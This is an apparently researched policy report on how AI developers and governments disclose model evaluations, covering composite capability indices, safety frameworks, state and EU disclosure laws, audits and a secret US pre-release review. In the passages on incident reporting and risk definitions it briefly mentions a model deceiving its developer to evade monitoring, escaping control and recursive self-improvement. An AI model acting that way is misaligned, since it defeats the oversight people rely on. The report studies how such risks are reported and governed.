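Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could replace large groups of leading researchers or greatly accelerate their work. It cited its capability index when it decided that Sonnet 5.5 was below this threshold. The index, it says, "combines many tests into a single score". Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Haiku 5.5 was "well below" Opus 5.5.

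The summaries omit the names and weights of the tests in the index, the range of the scale and the margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 1.19 points is large or trivial. Two models released in the same month also don't show a trend.

The index is probably a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public composite of AI benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI. In a changelog entry of April 8, 2026, for the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes its "internal fork of ECI", a separately modified copy, from the public leaderboard. If the index in the later summaries is this fork, outsiders can't assume that it has the same components as the public version.

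The index affects the verdict only indirectly. Anthropic first decided on other grounds that Opus 5.5 was below the research threshold, then used the index to support the claim that Sonnet 5.5 was no stronger. This reasoning holds only if general capability is a good guide to research ability. A model could score lower because it was worse at many unrelated tasks, and still be better at the engineering that AI research requires.

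The evidence on Opus 5.5 is more direct. Anthropic built an internal test from engineering problems its staff had solved, and it thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Opus 5.5 was 29 points short. Anthropic also says it has not seen AI cause a "sustained doubling" in the pace of its progress. But it does not disclose the speed-up it measured, so readers can't tell whether it was 10% or 90%.

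Other developers use different thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares those in twelve companies' frameworks. One of OpenAI's thresholds requires a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic would have passed its threshold of a doubling, but OpenAI would not have reached this one. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as its example, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could not test a company's results against that wording, even with every component score.

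### What reporting standards ask for

Evaluators could fill some of these gaps by following advice that is already published. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends that developers and outside testers state a test's purpose and method, the model and settings they used, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest.

The Canadian guidance says that evaluators should make clear how they calculate a measure, for example with "the mathematical equation or code for computing it", and explain why they chose it. It does not mention weights, but the equation for a weighted average contains them, so a developer that followed this advice for a composite would have to publish and justify the weights.

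ISED Canada also wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. Anthropic accounts for this uncertainty in some summaries. For example, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts and against Opus 5 in five, a difference Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise. But it gives the capability index to two decimal places without a similar warning.

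ISED Canada accepts that evaluators must withhold some information, such as dangerous test questions, attack methods, and enough of the test set to stop developers from training on it. It suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies than to the public. A scoring formula would fall under these exceptions only if publishing it would help someone misuse a model or spoil the test.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is narrower. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The document covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and tells evaluators to measure the sub-components of a skill separately and to document how they combine repeated attempts at a question. A model that solves a problem in one of five attempts scores 100% if one success is enough, 20% if the evaluator averages the attempts, and 0%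 if most attempts have to succeed.

The network suggests an average for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It does not ask for the weights between different tests, and it leaves out of scope the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards and the judgements of human experts. Anthropic does much of its weighing in those three areas. Still, some of the advice would be useful for any composite. The network recommends numbered versions for evaluations, which would have made the changes to Artificial Analysis's index easier to follow. It also considers it good practice for evaluators to agree on their methods before they collect data, which for a composite would mean that the developer settles the weights before seeing the scores.

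*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a score to its source. The format has five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite, a single benchmark, a split (one part of the benchmark) and a metric. In the paper's example, someone claims that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The full path shows that the figure comes from Artificial Analysis and measures accuracy on the advanced problems in a benchmark called MATH-500.

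If readers had such a path for each test in Anthropic's index, they would know what the index contained but not how much each test counted, because none of the five levels is a weight. Two benchmarks in the same composite would have paths of the same form even if one counted for 25% of the score and the other for 2%, so a developer would have to publish the weights as well.

Reuel and colleagues also used the format to audit about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results diverged by more than 5% in about half the cases. The researchers took their data from existing databases, so some of the missing settings may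 have been public elsewhere. Because results diverge, an outsider with the right weights could still get a different composite by using another organisation's component scores.

Their comparison of earlier formats includes STREAM, another reporting standard. They judge that STREAM partly covers what an evaluation report should contain but omits records of individual test runs and descriptions of benchmarks.

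### Twelve safety frameworks compared

A system card covers one model, while a safety framework describes what outsiders can expect from the next one. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

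The study's overall score is itself a composite, and the study publishes its weights, along with a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The four parts (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance) count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, which average to its overall 34%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median company scored 18%.

Because the weights are public, readers can check how secure Anthropic's first place is. Its lead comes mostly from governance, where OpenAI scored 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three parts shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first. SaferAI also discloses that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%, so readers can look at G42's scores with particular care.

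On disclosure, the five best-known developers differ widely:

| Developer | Overall score | Score for public disclosure of risk | What the framework promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | Summaries of test results |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | Scope of testing, results by category and reasons for major releases |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | Risks it covers and documentation for its models |
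| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | Capabilities it tracks, with no commitment to publish results |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | Risks it covers and test results |

None of the promises in the table includes numerical weights. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons comes closest to a commitment to explain how it weighed the evidence. The frameworks also don't specify what results the safeguards must achieve. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable limits, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed, and no company scored above 10% for having them. Readers therefore have no limit to compare with a published attack rate such as Haiku 5.5's 7.1%.

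The companies are better at describing how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Executives usually make the final decision, as they do at OpenAI. Anthropic's framework gave the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Naver, a South Korean technology company, is unusual in leaving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that might review such decisions, but version 3.0 of its framework mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

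Executives can also consider factors that no test of the model measures. Google DeepMind may justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. Other companies' behaviour can therefore affect the decision without being listed as a component, so the same test results could lead to a refusal one year and a release the next.

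It is reasonable to leave companies some discretion because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work for more capable models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and they also acknowledge that a company that is careful in practice may score low because its paperwork is thin. They graded the commitments in the companies' frameworks and did not check how well the companies' procedures work.

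Their scores are also becoming outdated. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation for that change, so outsiders could dispute its reasoning. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification when Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their policies.

xAI's record shows how little a good score for promised disclosure can mean. The company had committed to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of its framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's cybersecurity results exceeded them. xAI published the final version in August 2025, without those thresholds.

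## What does the law require developers to disclose?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk by the time they release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires a fuller account, but mostly for a regulator rather than the public.

None of these laws mentions component scores, composite weights or aggregation rules by name. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest because signatories must tell the regulator how they scored each relevant evaluation and how they judge the overall risk.

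### Who has to report, and on which risks

The three state laws share most of their wording: *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which was SB 315 before it passed.

All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer", and only large frontier developers have to summarize their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about their models, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not test results.

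The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

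This definition leaves out many of the tests in a typical system card. A developer doesn't have to report how often its model makes things up, or whether it treats both sides of a political argument equally. Some cybersecurity tests may also fall outside the definition, because a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant is overseeing it.

The list also omits the automation of AI research, which is where Anthropic uses its composite capability index. Anthropic could therefore argue that the state laws don't require it to report on the index. A regulator could reply that faster AI research might produce a model that escapes control, or that the index falls under a catch-all item in all three laws covering "other steps taken" to fulfil the developer's safety framework.

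The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code adds harmful manipulation to the risks that its signatories must assess.

### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
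| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What large developers report about evaluations | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators | Same as California | Same, in a machine-readable format | All relevant results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and why it accepts the risk |
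| Who receives it | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| When | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; anything that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same as California | Same as California | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, sensitive commercial and security information |
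| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | External evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Component scores, weights or aggregation rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not named, but results and scoring methods are covered |

California and the EU differ most in who receives developers' disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The reports that the EU's AI Office receives are much better than the ones published in California.

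Still, the regimes have a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. This fits how large developers already work, and it lets them decide how to combine their test results into a verdict.

### Disclosure at release, not before the decision

Under all three state laws, a large developer must publish its summaries "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. A developer can therefore decide privately to deploy a model, release the model and the report at the same time, and comply. The laws allow the information to appear in a system card, so Anthropic's practice of publishing a card at about the same time as the model fits the laws well.

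A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, but not by giving it to outsiders mainly for testing. A preview for a few paying customers would therefore require a report, but opening the same model to everyone a month later apparently would not, unless the developer had substantially modified it since the preview. Yet the wider release might deserve more scrutiny, because far more people could misuse the model.

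A model may also be risky before any customer has it. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to submit a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment for models their own staff use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency. All three states exempt them from public-records requests.

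The states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But this duty will rarely reveal bad test results. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the deception happens in such a test, the developer can leave it to the ordinary summary.

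### Omission and redaction

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois copied this rule almost word for word.

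However, the rule applies only to information that a developer removes from a document, so it doesn't cover what a summary leaves out. A developer that published a 200-page assessment with the weights blacked out would have to give a reason, but it could publish a two-page summary that doesn't mention the weights without explaining anything. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret is therefore better off publishing a summary.

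The EU's Code largely avoids this problem in the regulator's copy, because it specifies what the full report has to contain. The public version has the same weakness as the American summaries, because it needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and signatories can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### Would a state's general duties reach the weights?

In the state laws, "weight" means one of the learned numbers inside a model. Any duty to disclose a composite's weights would come from the laws' more general requirements. The answer is also different for component scores than for the composite's weights.

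In the invented example, Model A scored only 40 on loss of control, one of its three tests, but passed because its equal-weight composite was 75 and the pass mark was 70. Suppose the developer's public report in California gives only the composite and the pass mark.

SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and of "the results of those assessments". The developer could argue that an average is a summary in the ordinary sense of the word, but "results" is plural, and a reader can't tell from a 75 how the model did on loss of control. The 75 could also mislead, since many readers would take it as reassuring about all three risks, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but it would be hard to call the bare 75 reasonable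 when the developer knew about the 40. The law probably requires at least a fair indication of the weak result, although not necessarily the exact score.

The case for disclosing the weights is weaker. It rests mainly on the safety framework, which has to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". If the threshold is 70 on a weighted average, a reader needs the formula to understand how the developer assesses it. The law's preamble also supports a broad reading of this requirement, since the legislature wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

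On the other hand, the legislature listed in detail what developers must publish, including the languages a model supports, but did not include the weights behind a composite score. The law also says that a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Canada's advice to publish the equation behind a score looks like this kind of best practice. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach", which would make it difficult to persuade a court that the general wording imposes a demanding duty.

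New York's RAISE Act is more favourable to disclosure than California's law. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The RAISE Act also lacks the sentence that makes best practice optional. If a developer's threshold is a weighted average, New York's attorney general could argue fairly convincingly that a detailed description includes the weights. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

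New York could also settle the question without another statute. The new office may adopt rules to implement the law, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. They don't include scoring formulas, but the list is not exhaustive.

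Illinois requires its summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is a small argument for publishing component scores, because nobody can verify a composite without them. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, also lists the format among the law's requirements. But the format requirement does not oblige developers to provide numbers, since a file containing only the sentence "we judged the risk to be low" is also machine-readable. It only makes numbers easier to use if developers provide them.

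These arguments give little basis for requiring disclosure of weighting that nobody has written down. A framework may describe a committee that considers all the evidence and uses its judgement, as OpenAI's does. This accurately describes how the developer approaches its thresholds, and a regulator could hardly demand the weights in a formula that doesn't exist. In New York, the regulator could perhaps ask for more detail about which evidence the committee usually trusts most.

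### Published weights become binding

The state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that puts its weights in its framework would break the law if it used different weights for a particular model. If it made a material change to the weights in the framework, it would have to publish the new version with a justification. Raising the weight on loss of control from a quarter to a half would lower Model A's score from 79.4 to 66.25 and turn a pass into a fail, so the developer could hardly call that change immaterial.

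These duties would make it harder to adjust a formula to suit a favoured model. But the developer has 30 days after a change to publish it, so it could change the weights, release a model under them the next day, and explain them nearly a month later.

The same duties also give developers a reason to keep formulas out of their frameworks, because a company that describes its approach in general terms has more freedom and less legal risk than one that commits to numbers. New York limits this incentive somewhat by requiring detail, but in California the legally safest framework is probably rather vague.

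### What the EU's regulator receives

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies, with results, criteria and metrics. A composite score is a metric, and a developer would have trouble describing one in detail without saying how to calculate it.

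Signatories to the Code of Practice report this information without waiting for a request. The Code's safety chapter requires a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The report describes the tasks in these evaluations and how the signatory ran them, drew out the model's full ability, and scored the answers. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official could use these samples to check whether a scoring rule gives sensible results.

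This comes close to a duty to disclose component scores. It is less clear whether it covers the weights, because a description of how a developer scored each test need not explain how it combined them. But the Code also requires signatories to describe and justify, in their frameworks, how they will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. Judging the overall risk requires a rule for combining the separate risks, even if the rule is only that each must be acceptable on its own.

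The Model Report must also justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Model A, it would no longer hold if loss of control counted for more than about 43% of the composite. A developer that relied on a weighted formula like this one but left it out of the report could hardly claim to have justified its decision in detail.

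The Code allows developers to express risk in several ways, including qualitative ones, and prescribes no formula, so a developer may do without numerical weights. But if it uses them to decide that a risk is acceptable, they are part of the reasoning that the Code requires it to explain. The same applies to informal weighting. A signatory that discounted a worrying test because experts were unimpressed would need to say so in its justification.

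The Code's main limits are that it is voluntary and that outside researchers may never see the explanation a developer gives the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act, but can show compliance in another way.

### External evaluators under the Code

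Signatories do have to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through the full process. The developer must not have found any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that could be expected to raise the risk. The new model also must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error.

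The Code therefore contains its own strict aggregation rule, under which a single higher score rules out the exception regardless of lower scores elsewhere. Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests" would not meet this standard without more evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5, which beat two stronger models on part of a biology test, might fail it if that test counted as a relevant benchmark. But the developer initially chooses the benchmarks, and any benchmark it leaves out has zero weight.

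The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator in good time and can't find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. Few organisations meet all these requirements, so the exception meets a practical need, but it could also benefit a developer whose confidentiality terms put evaluators off. A signatory that relies on either exception has to justify this in its Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object.

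When external evaluators take part, they test the model but don't necessarily learn how much their findings counted relative to the developer's. The Model Report must include any reports they make available, as far as confidentiality allows, and state whether outsiders' input informed the decision to proceed. The AI Office can then compare the evaluators' conclusions with the developer's.

### Audits in Illinois and California

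An outsider can also see the weights through an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the annual independent audit the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. If a composite score determined whether a model met a threshold, the auditor would probably need the component scores and weights to check that the developer had followed its framework. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

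The public sees much less. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Even if they ask to see the report, the developer may redact it. Illinois exempts any unredacted version they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one another way.

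The audit also has a narrow purpose. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. A developer that gave loss of control a weight of 1%, said so in its framework, and applied the formula faithfully could receive a clean audit. The report has to explain the audit's methodology, which is different from that of the developer's tests. An auditor might criticize a bad formula anyway, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

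An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The version that became law does not include them.

California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency through a public website where people could also report misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 description of the bill. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, each auditor would also file a standard operating procedure detailed enough for a third party to assess whether its audits followed accepted best practice.

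That procedure would describe the auditor's methods, not the developer's, so it would cover weights only if the auditor had its own scoring formula. Two other provisions in the 2025 version are more useful. One forbids an auditor to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a report. The other requires the auditor to keep the documents needed to demonstrate the basis of its result, so if a dispute arose over a composite, there would at least be a record of how the auditor reached its conclusion.

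As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Each organisation would have to submit a plan for judging whether risks were acceptably low. The certifier, not the developer, would therefore set any weights. This would keep developers from adjusting a formula to favour their own models, though certifiers competing for customers might be tempted to adopt a lenient one.

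### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

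The administration then set up a Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, in October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the official Emil Michael to establish ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By early December, it had given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

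This deadline applies nationally and falls a year before the first audits in Illinois. But hiring an auditor would show outsiders how a developer weighs its tests only if the auditor had the right to see the developer's reasoning and publish it. The Illinois statute sets what auditors can see and what the developer must publish afterwards. Under a voluntary accord, the contract between the auditor and the company that pays it would set these terms, unless the government persuades companies to accept common ones.

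### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in how much they prescribe.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. This would change the timing of disclosure more than any of the state laws. A regulator can't approve a release without evidence, so the developer would have to hand over its results before the decision. An official who received only a composite score of 75 would have good reason to ask what went into it. The public might still see nothing, since licensing is between the developer and the government. Hashim and colleagues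 say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues rank it with the MONITOR Act as the strongest and most comprehensive legislation so far. Like the MONITOR Act, it provides for evaluations and a power to block models, so it raises the same question of how much of a developer's evidence the regulator would see before it had to act.

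The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its full title includes "National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the same 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model as the state laws. A less prescriptive statute leaves more of the detail to the regulator or to developers. That could favour disclosing weights, because an agency can add a technical requirement by rule more easily than Congress can by statute, but it could also mean that nobody adds one.

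Trahan revised the bill in November, and two of the changes affect disclosure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human help. The state laws don't list this risk. If the category became law, Anthropic would find it much harder to argue that its capability index falls outside its reporting duties.

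The November version also makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. In the July version, the federal rules would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. That might have stopped states from requiring developers to publish the weights behind their composite scores. Neither of the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

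Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, and will treat it as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The federal rules must include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and must aim to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. But Illinois doesn't expressly require them to include a public summary of test results. In California and New York, a developer can substitute federal rules only for the duty to report incidents, so it would still have to publish its summaries there.

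## What do governments disclose about their own tests?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can all test AI models themselves, but they differ widely in how much they disclose. The UK publishes results for some models, broken down by type of risk. The US government used to publish reports on individual models, but it stopped in 2026 and has kept the rules of its new pre-release review secret. The EU can force a developer to open a model for evaluation, but it has no specific duty to publish what it finds.

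### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a review for "covered frontier models", meaning AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. A legal analysis on Mondaq traces the order to models such as Claude Mythos that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

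The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that 30 days is a maximum, not a waiting period. Trusted partners often get a model before the public does, so the government could see it more than a month before its public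 release.

The order gives the government no veto, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a developer that ignored the review could still face restrictions under another law.

The text is clear that the benchmarking process is classified, but less clear about whether the agencies set the threshold for a covered model as part of that process or separately. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company that built a model has no guarantee of seeing its component scores.

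A developer that doesn't know the aggregation rule may be unable to predict whether its model is covered. Suppose the government scores cyber capability with three tests, and a model gets 90 for finding software flaws, 60 for exploiting them and 30 for moving through a network undetected. If the threshold is 70, the model is covered if the government uses the highest score but not if it uses the average, which is 60. Even if the developer ran similar tests and got the same three scores, it would not know whether its model was covered.

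### The limited releases of June 2026

The government influenced releases before the framework existed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. On June 26, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

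The same day, OpenAI said it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, and OpenAI did not name any of them.

The White House described its role as collaboration with the developers. OpenAI had agreed to a request, and the new order created no power to refuse a release. But Anthropic had been under a directive, which Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* attributes to export controls, a power separate from the order. In practice, the administration decided who could use Mythos 5 and who could use Sol. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

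Outsiders had no published standard for judging these decisions. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although Anthropic had pitched Fable as the safer version. Officials may have had a good reason, since they allowed Mythos only for a small group, but they could also have relied on test results that favoured Mythos, or on something unrelated to testing. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in his field thought the action against Fable had a factual basis.

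OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The government may have had a lower threshold, had different evidence or been more cautious. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

### The framework nobody can read

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the voluntary AI framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

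Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way, which companies with existing testing relationships would know about. Other companies would have to decide whether to submit their models for testing under a framework they had not read. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that these companies would stay out for this reason. It also reports that officials were planning a public event to promote the framework.

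*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, as of August, the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but officials told companies they were considering whether to include them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The developers the framework might cover next therefore had the least chance to learn what it required.

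The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". His statement confirms that a review happened, but not what the government tested or how the model scored.

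The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit it filed on September 1, which also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The government soon produced 132 pages, in which Marcus found nearly everything of interest redacted (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

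At the end of October, the government refused to hand over any of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account and describes the government's letter and its index of the documents.

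According to Bot Mutiny, the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft of an executive order on AI security. The other 28 are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The first is dated June 25, a day before OpenAI announced its limited release of Sol, so some may concern the June releases.

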